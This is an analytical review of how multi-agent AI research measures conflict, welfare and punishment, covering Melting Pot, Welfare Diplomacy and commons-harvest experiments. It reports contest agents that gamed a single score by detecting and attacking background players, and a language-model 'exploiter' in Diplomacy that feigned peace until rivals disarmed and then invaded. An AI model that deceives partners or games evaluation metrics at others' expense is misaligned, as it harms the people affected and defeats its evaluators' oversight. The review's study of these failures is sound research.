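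This is the same problem as choosing a baseline for the efficiency gap, and a scale based on the rules of the game avoids part of it. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a 2024 contest in which language-model agents haggled, organised strikes and negotiated alliances in text. They scaled each score by its theoretical minimum and maximum, so no entry could look good merely because the others were bad. The average entry, running on a small 2024 language model, scored 0.43. Such limits are much harder to find for a grid world with a thousand moves per agent.

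### What happens to the background players

The focal score doesn't show how returns are divided among the focal players or what each background player receives. Agapiou and colleagues leave both to secondary scores, and they list whether agents will share returns fairly or the winner will take all as a question for future research. To judge whether agents are fit for practical use, they propose one score for the background players' average return and another for how equal those players' returns are. The background players stand in for the people a deployed system might affect.

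In 2021, Leibo and colleagues compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which trained on shared reward. As in the later tests by Agapiou and colleagues, the prosocial agents did worse overall on the main score, partly because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could take advantage of them. But the background players generally earned more when playing with them. The exceptions were two families of games, Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their share of the work.

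The choice between selfish and prosocial training depends on whose reward counts. A developer who looked only at the focal score would generally pick the selfish agents, and the unfamiliar agents that met them would generally earn less reward as a result.

The two secondary scores can also move in opposite directions. In Chicken in the Matrix, a game for eight players, the prosocial agents greatly raised the background players' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this is probably because some background players found a cooperator to exploit and others did not.

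Neither secondary score covers every scenario. Leibo and colleagues calculated them only for scenarios in which background players were the majority, because the others had too few background players to measure. They also left out zero-sum games, where the background players lose whatever the focal players gain.

### A contest ranked on one number

The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked teams by focal per-capita return alone, scaled by the best and worst results in Agapiou and colleagues' experiments. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final round, where the organisers tested their agents in 51 unseen scenarios drawn from four games. Eight teams beat the best earlier result.

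The organisers wanted to reward "cooperative intelligence", which they defined as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The score measures only how well an agent achieves its own goals. The organisers relied on the choice of scenarios to account for social welfare, using only those where an agent could do well for itself and for the group at once. But even in these scenarios, an agent may do better by getting rid of the others than by cooperating with them.

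Some entries gained by attacking background players. In one recorded episode of Territory, two focal agents together eliminated the only background player and divided its land between them. If all three players would otherwise have earned 30 each, and the two survivors take over the victim's share, the focal score rises from 30 to 45 per agent. The total stays at 90, so collective return would not reveal the attack either. The attack would show in the background player's return, which falls to zero.

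Among the top teams, a high focal return often came with a low return for the background players. The problem was worst among entries that followed hand-written rules instead of learning, and the winner was one of these. Its rules included a way to tell focal players from background players. This defeats the safeguard in Melting Pot's design, because an aggressive agent can then spare other focal players and attack only background players.

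Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. They had defined social welfare as the plain sum "for simplicity", while acknowledging alternatives such as Nash welfare. They also regret averaging over the four games, because the top two teams did very well in some and badly in others.

Noise doesn't explain these results. The order of the teams stayed the same when the organisers recalculated the scores without the best and worst quarters of the episodes. Smith and colleagues did a similar check in the later contest, and the same three agents ranked highest under four ranking methods. Such checks show that a ranking is stable, but the scores behind it can still reward the wrong behaviour.

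Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, asked what the high scorers in the Melting Pot contest were good at. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it requires, such as reciprocity or following conventions. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these skills and fitted a statistical model to each entry. The model predicts an entry's score in a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one for each skill. If the scenario requires the skill, the number is the entry's estimated ability in it. If not, the number is the entry's "base chance", which is the same for every skill the scenario doesn't require.

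Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no benefit.

The evidence from base chances is weaker than it looks. If a scenario has one demand and an entry's ability to meet it is 0.6, raising the base chance from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the predicted score from 0.32 to 0.44, because the base chance enters the product six times. Any generally competent entry will therefore tend to get a high base chance, whether or not it neglects cooperation. The differences in reciprocity and convention following are stronger evidence, but they are still uncertain because some demands occur in only a handful of scenarios and the model predicted some entries too poorly to be used for them.

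### Welfare against warfare in Diplomacy

One early study put a welfare score and attack counts on the same graph. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. In the standard game, one player's gain is always another's loss. In the adapted version, each player earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and tries to collect as many points as possible over a fixed number of years. Each unit therefore lowers its owner's score by a point a year, but a country without units is easy to invade.

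Language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played against copies of themselves. Mukobi and colleagues measured welfare by the geometric mean of the seven players' points per year. They could calculate the highest possible value, unlike in most grid worlds. It is about 4.8, which the players reach if they peacefully divide the 34 supply centres and disband all their units in the first year, so that six of them earn 5 points a year and one earns 4.

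They plotted this welfare score against two counts of warfare, and acknowledge a flaw in each:

- Supply centres stolen per turn: a centre counts as stolen whenever it passes from one player to another, even if its owner gave it up willingly as part of a trade.
- Unit conflicts per turn: a conflict occurs when two or more units try to enter the same province, even if they belong to the same player, who has simply made a mistake.

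In practice, the models did not seem to give centres away. Individual games also suggested that most conflicts among the most proficient models were not mistakes of this kind. The weaker models' conflicts are harder to interpret, because confusion could look like aggression. The averages are rough, with only five games per model.

The two axes of such a graph, warfare and welfare, are linked by the rules of the game. Attacking requires units, and every unit lowers its owner's points, so warlike groups tend to score lower. The geometric mean can add to this effect. If one player takes two centres from another and their yearly points change from 5 each to 7 and 3, the total is still 10, but the geometric mean falls from 5 to about 4.6. A graph that used the total instead could show a weaker link between warfare and welfare.

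The link between attack counts and welfare can also disappear. Mukobi and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the game in which every player claims one neutral centre, waits, and disbands its army in an agreed year. The attack count is zero whatever the year, but they proved that, with six or more players, each year of delay leaves someone worse off and nobody better off.

Even together, the two scores don't show whether a group has high welfare and few attacks only because nobody has yet tried to take advantage of it. GPT-4 had the highest welfare of any model tested, and its players mostly disarmed over time. Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one of these players with an exploiter, which played along until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, and then invaded. The exploiter benefited, and its victims often left themselves undefended and went on attributing peaceful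 motives to it long after the invasion began. The study measures this weakness with another score, *exploitability*, which is how many more points a player gets by turning on the others than by playing as they do.

### What would settle the question

The invented episodes show that neither collective return nor Peace measures both kinds of conflict. B has no attacks but a lower total than C, and it has the same Peace score as A with half the harvest. How often this matters in practice is an open question. If groups that attack each other nearly always harvest less, collective return would be a good enough guide to both kinds. To find out, researchers could train a few hundred groups with different algorithms in many games and measure the two kinds of conflict directly. They could estimate harm by replaying episodes without the shots, and avoidable loss by searching for outcomes that every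 agent would prefer. One score would be enough if it put the groups in nearly the same order as the direct measurements, and if adding Peace or equality didn't improve the predictions for games left out of the analysis.

A good result on that test would still not justify ranking a contest on one score, because the groups tested, unlike the contest teams, would not have been trying to maximise the score at other agents' expense. Trivedi and colleagues' belief that several welfare measures would have prevented antisocial play was also formed in hindsight. They could rank the old entries again with the background players' returns included, but the teams built those entries for the old rule. A fairer test would randomly assign teams to a contest ranked on focal return alone or one ranked on both focal and background returns, then compare how the background players fare. The nearest existing experiment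 is Gallego's, which showed some language models only the average return and others all four scores, but it measured the groups' earnings, not the harm their members did.

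## When tagging raises the group's harvest

The commons experiment by Perolat and colleagues is the clearest case of attacks and the group's harvest rising together. Late in training, their agents tagged one another more and more often while the harvest recovered from a collapse. A researcher would conclude that conflict got worse if they counted tags, but that it eased if they counted apples.

### A field that can die

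Twelve agents share a large open map. The chance that an apple grows back on an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Picking from a thick patch reduces the group's harvest little, because the apples soon grow back. Thinning a patch to its last one or two apples slows its growth tenfold, and taking the last one stops regrowth there until the next episode. Perolat and colleagues designed the map so that one agent can't clear it alone, but several harvesting at once easily can.

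Each agent is a Q-learner of the kind used in Gathering and learns only from the apples it eats. A hit from the five-square-wide beam removes the target from play for 25 steps.

### Boom, collapse and recovery

Harvests were high for about the first 900 episodes, a phase Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety". The agents wandered and ate the apples they came across, slowly enough for the stock to renew itself. They found no benefit in tagging and soon learned not to do it, so Peace rose. They also learned to head for the densest patches, and sustainability began to fall.

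In the next phase, "tragedy", every agent harvested as fast as it could and the patches had no time to recover. All the agents had become better at picking apples, but at the low point the group collected less than half as many per episode as at the start, when its members had moved at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, in a phase the paper calls "maturity". Agents learned that when apples are very scarce, tagging a rival saves apples that the rival would have taken. They then learned to tag when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell steadily, while return and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. In a recorded episode from late in training, the apple stock lasts until the episode ends.

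### How time-outs protect the stock

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents in play. A tagged agent can't eat for 25 steps, so frequent tagging reduces the number of harvesters to a level the field can support.

In a hypothetical example, a field starts with 150 apples and grows 0.6 apples per step until it is bare. Each agent in play picks one apple every ten steps. Twelve agents take 1.2 apples per step, twice what grows, so the field is bare after 250 steps and the group has 300 apples. Six agents pick apples as fast as they grow, so they can continue for all 1,000 steps and collect 600. Keeping six of the twelve out of play at all times takes 240 tags, or 20 per agent. If the agents share the time-outs equally, each ends with 50 apples instead of 25, even though it spends half the episode out of play.

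The same numbers show why adding up the harm of separate tags can be misleading. Each time-out leaves its target 2.5 apples worse off, because a single tag more or less hardly affects the stock. Over 240 tags, that adds up to 600 apples, as much as the entire harvest. Yet with no tags at all, every agent would have had 25 apples fewer. Rerunning an episode with one shot removed would reveal only the harm to the agent it hit, and would miss the benefit that all agents get from the general practice of tagging.

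### Tagging or fewer harvesters?

Perolat and colleagues also ran the experiment without the beam. The agents frequently exhausted the stock before the end of the episode, and their final sustainability was considerably lower than that of agents with the beam. This is good evidence that the beam helped to preserve the stock. The paper's text compares only sustainability, though, so it doesn't show how much the harvest fell.

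The control run also does not show how the beam helped. Perhaps it only reduced the number of harvesters, in which case any other way of removing agents from the field would work as well. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports very productive runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. These runs support this explanation, since that agent stayed out of the harvest without needing to be tagged.

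Alternatively, it may matter which agents get tagged and where. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them out of it and collected more apples. It generally kept the apple stock in its territory healthy, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map.

A single tagger probably can't keep many of its eleven rivals in time-out at once, so the total number of harvesters may not have fallen much. Tagging had a larger effect on who could enter one area. An agent that has a patch to itself bears the whole loss if it strips the patch, so it has a reason not to. The agent that Perolat and colleagues trained by itself behaved similarly.

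The paper does not report two controls that would help separate these explanations. The first would replace the beam with random removals, as frequent and as long as those caused by tagging in the mature group. If the harvest recovered just as well, having fewer harvesters would be enough to explain the result. If it recovered less, the remainder would come from the choice of targets or from territories. The second control would switch off the beam after training and let the mature agents keep playing. If they stripped the field at once, that would show that they had not learned restraint and that only the time-outs had been protecting the stock.

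*SocialJax* offers a weaker test because zapped agents respawn, so zapping can move harvesters around but doesn't keep them out of play for long. Guo and colleagues found that selfish agents left an average of about one apple on the open Commons Harvest map, as expected if recovery depends on removing harvesters. But their agents use a different learning algorithm and may not have learned to use the beam, which is hard to check because the measures for this game don't include the number of zaps.

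### Walls and owners

Perolat and colleagues built four more maps to see what happens when every agent can defend a territory. Three have the same apple layout and differ only in their walls. The regions on the first have one entrance each, those on the second have two additional entrances, and the third has no interior walls. The fourth map has single entrances again, but the apples in one corner are closer together and so grow back faster.

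Returns became less equal as it became easier to keep others out. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to exclude the others could take most of the reward for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on the basic map, but the others never caught up on the map with a richer corner. Learning first gave no such advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no walls.

These comparisons follow the same agents over thousands of episodes, so they distinguish a lasting monopoly from a series of lucky winners, which the equality score of a single episode can't do. A monopoly may involve no avoidable welfare loss, since the owner might be worse off under any arrangement that let the others in, but it still harms the agents that the owner tags at the entrance.

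Walls may also protect apples when no agent fires. Guo and colleagues mixed restrained agents with selfish ones. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced everyone else's returns, typically by taking the last apple in a patch. On the closed map, which has two rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do this. After stripping one room, a lone selfish agent still had to find the entrance to the other.

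The effect of walls also depended on how selfish the agents were. Completely selfish agents earned about the same on both maps, 71 on the closed one, where walls divided the field, and 67 on the open one. When agents gave others' rewards a weight of 0.25, they earned 191 on the closed map and only 70 on the open one.

Agapiou and colleagues describe their test scenarios for the closed map as if exclusion were the best available solution. They acknowledge that taking turns might produce as many apples with less inequality, but they have never seen agents learn to do it. Their main score wouldn't reward turn-taking either, because it doesn't measure how the focal agents divide their returns.

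### Everyone tags, but a mixed group would harvest more

Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to study whether an individual agent gains by tagging. They measured the average returns of taggers and non-taggers in every mix of the two, at several points in training.

After 500 episodes, even before the collapse, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the other players' returns, whichever policy those players used.

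After 3,000 episodes, tagging was the *dominant* choice, meaning that an agent got a higher return by tagging regardless of what the others did. At equilibrium, all twelve agents therefore tag. But the average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, so the agents' incentives lead to more tagging than is best for the group.

In groups with more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers faced fewer shots, while the non-taggers shared the undefended apples with more competitors.

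As the harvest recovered, the agents spent more and more time putting one another out of play, so conflict defined as harm to other agents rose throughout. Conflict defined as avoidable welfare loss fell, although the equilibrium still yields less than the best mix.

Closing this remaining gap may not benefit every agent, because the best mix may divide the apples unequally. Suppose everyone gets 40 apples when all twelve agents tag. In the best mix, the five taggers get 70 each and the seven non-taggers get 30 each, for an average of about 47. The seven would lose by switching to the mix, so the all-tagging outcome could be on the Pareto frontier if these were the only options. But if the agents drew lots for the roles in every episode, each could expect about 47 apples, and all would prefer the mix.

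The agents could also have harvested slowly without tagging, an option the diagram leaves out. At the start of training, agents that moved at random collected almost as many apples as the mature group later did with tagging. Their lack of skill kept the harvest slow enough to protect the stock, and time-outs later had a similar effect. Twelve skilled agents that chose to harvest slowly should be able to do at least as well as either group without tagging. The selfish agents in the experiment didn't learn to do this, because any agent that held back would have left apples for the others to take.

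### Where removing players gets in the way

Tagging seems to have had the opposite effect in Allelopathic Harvest, the game in which berries ripen faster when more plants share a colour. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained groups of 24 agents in an early version with 685 plants in five colours. Agents get a reward of 2 for a berry of their favourite colour and 1 for any other. Everyone benefits if the group settles on a single colour, but subgroups prefer different colours, and replanting takes time from eating.

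A hit from the beam removes its target for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode, or 2.5% of it. A 25-step time-out in the 1,000-step commons game takes up the same share.

When Köster and colleagues disabled the beam, the group's convention became stronger. The entropy of the berry colours, averaged over several runs, was lower than with the beam. This entropy is zero if all plants share one colour and highest if the five colours are equally common. It does not measure how many berries the agents ate, but a more uniform field ripens faster, so the agents had more to gain from such a field.

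Tagging probably affects the two games differently because of what the missing players would have done. In the commons game, they would have eaten from a stock that can die out, so their absence protected it. In Allelopathic Harvest, an eaten berry turns unripe and can ripen again, so eating does no lasting damage, while a player in time-out can't help with the replanting. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and zapping might also weaken the convention by helping subgroups defend areas planted in their own colour.

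In another comparison in this game, four subgroups of agents each had a different favourite colour. When all the plants were yellow from the start, the agents learned to leave them yellow, didn't zap one another, and ate as many berries as any group in the study. When each episode began with an even mixture of colours, they zapped more and ate far less. Disagreement over the colour increased both attacks and lost welfare, so measuring either would lead to the same conclusion.

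### Has the recovery happened again?

*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) describes the three phases of the commons experiment as an established pattern, but its results show only the first two. Its baseline is ten independent Q-learners with a time-out beam. Their average return peaked near 67 early in training, then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Training continued past episode 5,000, more than three times as long as the 2017 agents needed to begin recovering.

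This baseline group also tagged more than the three other groups in the study, whose agents received extra reward for a good reputation. An agent could damage its reputation by stripping a patch or by firing at a well-regarded agent. The three groups harvested more than the baseline, with average returns above 110.

The failure to recover doesn't refute the 2017 result, because the games differ. Wu's agents see only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw 20 squares ahead, which may have made it easier to find and hit a rival. The original would also be hard to replicate exactly, because Perolat and colleagues give the beam's length as both 10 and 20 squares, and the episode's length as both 1,000 and 1,100 steps.

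Other groups have recovered from a collapse, or avoided one, without relying on time-outs. In Xu and colleagues' version of Harvest, where a hit only moves its target, agents learned to harvest successfully under every algorithm, but they trained on a common objective, which gave them a direct reason to spare the stock. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports an early collapse and a recovery in groups where some agents learned to imitate how considerately others behaved. A curve that falls and rises again therefore does not by itself show that tagging saved the stock.

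In Mohamed and colleagues' version, the beam fines its target instead of removing it, so shooting can't reduce the number of harvesters. One kind of benevolent agent still learned restraint and collected twice as much as selfish agents. This kind of agent estimated how good the others' positions were, and an action that stripped a patch lost credit for making those positions worse.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies reproduces a recovery driven by tagging. *SocialJax* and *Gossip Agents* support the finding that selfish learners deplete the commons, and *OpenSocialJax* found that every team of language models eventually did too. The evidence that tagging can reverse the collapse still comes mainly from the original experiment and its control without the beam.

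## When tagging is punishment

In the commons experiment, time-outs could protect the apples no matter which agents they removed. A tag can also help by changing what its target does later. If a neighbour tags an agent every time it strips a patch bare, the agent may learn to leave the last few apples. Researchers call this kind of tagging punishment, or sanctioning.

Agents punish and attack with the same action, so a raw count of tags combines the two. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the beam to a car horn, which drivers use both to rebuke one another and to warn of danger. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that convention determines which acts express disapproval, so the physical act alone is not enough to identify it.

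Grid-world agents have no intentions to look up, so researchers have to distinguish punishment from competition by whom the agents tag and what the targets do next. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating in their formal model that every zap counts as disapproval and every passed-up chance to zap counts as approval, even though agents in both of their games also zap to compete for food.

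### What a fine costs the group

One punishing agent can be enough to police a group of five, as Hughes and colleagues found in their version of Harvest, where a hit costs the target 50 and the user 1. Purely selfish agents did badly in this game. The researchers then gave some agents an extra penalty for earning less than others. In its simplest form, such an agent's satisfaction is

u_i = r_i − (α / (N − 1)) × Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0)

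Here r_i is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and α is the strength of the aversion, which was 5 in the best results. Because rewards arrive at different times, the version used in training compares running totals in which older rewards count less. Every agent can see all the totals.

Suppose the averse agent and three others have 10 apples each, and a greedy harvester has 30. The averse agent's penalty for being behind is 5/4 × 20 = 25, which leaves it with a satisfaction of −15. If it fires at the harvester and fines it, its own reward drops to 9 and the harvester's to −20. It is now behind only the other three, by one apple each, so its satisfaction rises to 5.25 even though it has lost an apple.

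An agent averse to falling behind would gain just as much by fining another that had collected 30 apples without harming any patch as by fining one that had collected them by overharvesting. Its aversion discourages overharvesting only because an agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets ahead for a while. Timing therefore matters, and Hughes and colleagues found that effective policing developed only if the penalty arrived at the same time as the overharvesting.

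A group of five agents with one averse member ate far more apples than a selfish group and kept eating them until later in the episode. Collective return also rose, but Hughes and colleagues call the method grossly inefficient because the group lost so much reward to fines.

Apples eaten and collective return can therefore lead to different conclusions. Suppose a selfish group eats 400 apples and nobody fires, while a policed group eats 900. Each fine subtracts 51 from the collective return, so the policed group ends with 645 after five fines but only 390 after ten. With ten fines, its return is slightly lower than the selfish group's, even though it ate more than twice as many apples.

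Much of this loss comes from how the designers set the fine. A target loses 50 for an offence that may have gained it a single apple. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point to graduated sanctions, which range from mild to severe, as one of Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. A smaller fine might have deterred overharvesting with less loss of reward. No agent receives the fine, either. If it had gone to the other agents, each hit would have lowered the group's total by only 1.

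*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) used a transfer of this kind. Twelve agents learn together, and eight of them play in each 1,000-step episode. They eat berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. When an agent hits another with the beam, it loses 20 points and the target loses 35.

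In one version of the game, eating the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats it appears to the others in a different colour, and whoever hits this "marked" agent receives 35 points and clears the mark. The punisher loses 20 points for hitting, so it gains 15 overall. The target loses 35, so the group as a whole loses 20. An agent that hits an unmarked target receives nothing, so the group loses 55.

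Each correct punishment therefore lowers the collective return unless it prevents enough poisoning. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats, so the loss is offset if the punishment prevents an agent from eating about seven berries while poisoned.

### What the target can learn

The number of correct punishments in this game first rose steeply and then fell. Köster and colleagues attribute the rise to agents getting better at hitting marked players. The number fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries, which left less to punish. A researcher who only counted tags would have seen attacks rise and then fall, but would have missed that the early punishments probably helped cause the later decline.

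A control condition without any taboo supports this reading. Agents in it soon stopped tagging one another because they gained nothing by it, but they never learned to avoid the poison, which took effect too long after they ate the berry for them to connect the two. Few tags late in training could therefore mean either that agents obeyed a useful rule or that they had no rule and kept poisoning themselves.

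Punishment is less useful for getting agents to do something than for getting them to stop. Aversion to earning less than others helped in Harvest but not in Cleanup. An agent in Harvest that learns to avoid fines by staying away from sparse patches is already doing what the group needs. In Cleanup, a fined free-rider can respond in many ways, few of which involve cleaning the river. Hughes and colleagues say that punishment may encourage agents to try new things but doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

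They also give a theoretical reason, which is that an averse agent can only learn to police if there are defectors to fine early in training. According to their analysis, agents in Harvest learn to defect first, while the earliest behaviour in Cleanup already includes some cooperation.

The opposite aversion, to earning more than others, helped in Cleanup. An agent with this aversion can quickly shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for the others. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group avoided the heavy losses to fines. But the method only worked when a large proportion of the group had this aversion, because selfish members could exploit those who did.

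### Who gets hit

The "silly rule" in Köster and colleagues' title is a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents with both rules broke them more often at first and so had more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer taboo berries than agents with only the useful rule, even though twice as many colours were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. Their collective return was higher only in the middle of training. By the end, losses from enforcing the pointless rule may have offset the benefit.

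Köster and colleagues counted hits on marked and unmarked agents separately. They found that some populations with only the useful rule learned to punish accurately but later went back to hitting unmarked agents, while populations with both rules did not. A combined count would have mixed these harmful mistakes with enforcement.

A rule can be enforced accurately without being worth enforcing, though. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless taboo berry counts as accurate, but the agent still loses 35 points. Similarly, in Vinitsky and colleagues' version of Allelopathic Harvest, half of the sixteen agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

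In that game, researchers can use the players' colours to measure who gets zapped. A player takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so grey players are often free-riders. A norm-learning agent gets 0.2 extra reward for a zap that matches its prediction of what the group punishes, and loses 0.4 for one that doesn't. Vinitsky and colleagues calculated how likely players of each colour were to be zapped. If grey players are zapped 4% of the time and players of the dominant colour 1% of the time, planting the dominant colour cuts the risk to a quarter.

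Breaking the group's convention raised a player's risk of being zapped more in groups of norm-learning agents than in ordinary groups. On average over 20 training runs, the dominant colour covered more than half of the berry sites. This helps explain how the group's return could rise while the total number of zaps stayed the same.

These risks are more informative than the share of tags that hit rule-breakers, because that share depends on who is within range. If free-riders make up three quarters of the players within range, firing at random would hit them with about 45 out of 60 tags. Even the risk by colour can mislead in Allelopathic Harvest, because players turn grey by eating, so an agent that tags rivals only to get their berries will also tend to hit grey players. The comparison with ordinary agents, which also compete for berries, is better evidence of punishment than the risks in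 one group alone.

Punishment can also fall mainly on cooperators. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small language models played a game in which players contribute to the group and can punish one another. Players that contributed more received more punishment. The slope of punishment against the target's contribution was 0.62 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 for 7 billion and 0.41 for 14 billion. Allowing punishment slightly reduced contributions, whereas in the human experiment it sustained them. The models with the strongest pattern showed it in the first round, before there was anything to retaliate for. Much larger models may behave differently.

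Rewarding agents for punishing can fail more completely. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried Vinitsky and colleagues' method in the two-player Coin Game. Both agents came to punish every action, which earned them the extra reward for following the supposed norm, and neither learned to collect coins. A norm may be harder to learn from one partner than from fifteen neighbours, so this doesn't contradict the results in the larger game. But it shows that agents trained to sanction can produce a very high count of sanctions without deterring any particular behaviour.

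### When firing too little is the mistake

Melting Pot describes zapping as part of the solution in some of its test scenarios. In two scenarios on the open Commons Harvest map, five focal players play alongside two background players that overharvest. Melting Pot recommends that the focal players harvest sustainably and zap the background players whenever they come too close to a patch.

In one of these scenarios the visitors are "pacifists", which learned never to fire because training penalised them for it. If the focal players don't fire either, the attack count is zero and Peace is at its maximum while the visitors strip the patches. If the focal players defend the apples as intended, they commit every attack in the log. Their targets may not have taken an apple yet, since the advice is to fire as visitors approach. This is closer to guarding than to punishment, and measuring who broke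 a rule first would not capture the purpose of these attacks.

One scenario in Allelopathic Harvest calls for sanctions more directly. Fourteen focal players meet two visitors that may plant against the group's convention, and the designers write that the focal players should sanction any visitor that does.

In Clean Up, by contrast, one scenario has four background players that eat for the first 200 steps and then take a turn at cleaning. The designers warn that focal players might assume these players will never clean, become too focused on punishing them, and score badly. A high attack count here would be a sign of failure. The scores for all these scenarios are returns, so they don't show whether the most successful agents zapped as the designers expected.

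### Measures that would separate the cases

Three measurements would help to distinguish punishment from other attacks: which agents get hit, what the targets do afterwards, and how much reward the group earns before subtracting losses from sanctions. Researchers have used all three, though rarely together.

| Study | Who gets hit | Behaviour afterwards | Result without sanction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
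| Hughes and colleagues (2018) | – | – | Apples eaten |
| Köster and colleagues (2020) | Hits on marked and unmarked agents | Taboo berries eaten by the whole group | – |
| Vinitsky and colleagues (2021) | Risk of a zap for each colour | Colours planted by the whole group | – |
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* (2026) | Punishment by size of contribution | Punishment sent in the next round | Contributions |
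| Tang and colleagues (2026) | Punishment of defection and of cooperation | Defections by the target in each period | Collective reward before fines |

Other recent studies of these games use none of the three to assess punishment. Guo and colleagues (2025) don't measure zaps, and Xu and colleagues (2026) report only total zaps. Wu's *Gossip Agents* (2026) comes closer, because firing at a well-regarded agent can damage the shooter's reputation. But this makes the choice of target part of the agents' reward and doesn't measure how often they chose their targets well.

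Tang and colleagues build the first two measurements into the agents. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than a uniform distribution would. The agent then checks whether the other agent's rate of defection falls from one period to the next. If punishment failed in three of the ten periods considered, the agent punishes defection with a probability of 0.7. A low rate of defection never counts as a failure, since the threat of punishment may be keeping it low.

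These agents punished defection often and cooperation rarely, and they punished less when punishment had no effect. In the Coin Game, their collective reward before fines was 24.6, compared with 0.01 for a version without the defection network.

But the network treats any action that is especially bad for the punisher as defection. In the Coin Game, this identifies agents that take coins of the wrong colour. Where agents compete for scarce apples, it could identify a rival that simply reached an apple first, and an ordinary attack on that rival would then count as punishment.

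Leaving out sanction costs can also hide wasteful punishment. Tang and colleagues tested a version of their method that did not adapt its probability of punishing, and its collective reward in the Coin Game was almost the same, 24.617 against 24.628. The adaptive probability is supposed to avoid wasteful fines, but this score excludes fines, so the comparison can't show whether it did. Reporting the reward both before and after fines would show how much the group gained from better behaviour and how much it lost to fines.

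Behaviour after a tag is the hardest of the three to interpret. An agent in time-out can't overharvest, so a fair measurement has to start when it returns to play. A learning agent may also take thousands of episodes to change its policy. In that case its behaviour in the next 50 steps would show little, even if repeated tagging eventually deterred it.

### Should punishment count as conflict?

One argument for counting punishment as conflict is that the target loses just as much whatever the reason for the shot. If the agents in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest could have shown the same restraint without fines, they would all have been at least as well off, and the fines were an avoidable loss as well as costly harm. Leaving punishment out would also require researchers to decide which rules deserve enforcement. They couldn't decide this from how accurately agents target rule-breakers, because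 the silly-rule experiment shows that agents can enforce a useless rule very precisely.

The argument against counting punishment as conflict is that it can prevent more loss than it causes. In Harvest, policed groups had a higher collective return than selfish groups, even after fines. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe societies as groups of people who want different things and stay together because they have ways of resolving conflict. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which sanctions support. On this view, a sanction is part of how a group settles a conflict, and scoring it as more conflict would favour agents like Melting Pot's pacifists, which never fire at others but strip the apple patches.

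The first argument is stronger when the question is how much the agents hurt one another, because the answer would be incomplete without punishment. The second is stronger when the question is whether a group would be better off if its members stopped firing. The answer to that question depends on what the agents would do instead, which researchers can test by disabling the beam.

Whether punishment is worth the harm also depends on how long it lasts. In Köster and colleagues' game, punishment declined as agents learned to comply, and much of the harm was therefore temporary. A group that has to keep punishing its members at the same rate loses reward in every episode to maintain its restraint. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that this loss may not always be worthwhile, even when the norm works.

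## When the group loses without any attack

A group can also lose all its reward without any attacks. If no agent in Cleanup cleans the river, no apples grow and every agent ends the episode with nothing. This is a severe conflict when measured by lost welfare, but the attack count is zero. In the commons experiment, by contrast, attacks and the harvest rose together.

### Why each agent leaves the river to the others

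In Hughes and colleagues' version, new waste appears in the river with a probability of one half at each step, until it covers 40% of the water. Apple growth slows steadily as the waste builds up and stops at about that level. While a cleaner walks to the river and back, the others stay in the orchard and eat what grows, so the cleaner alone loses time for eating but gets only part of the benefit.

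In an invented example with five agents, an agent that cleans has half as much time to eat as one that never cleans.

| Agents that clean | Apples grown | Each cleaner eats | Each non-cleaner eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 280 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 300 | 50 | 100 |
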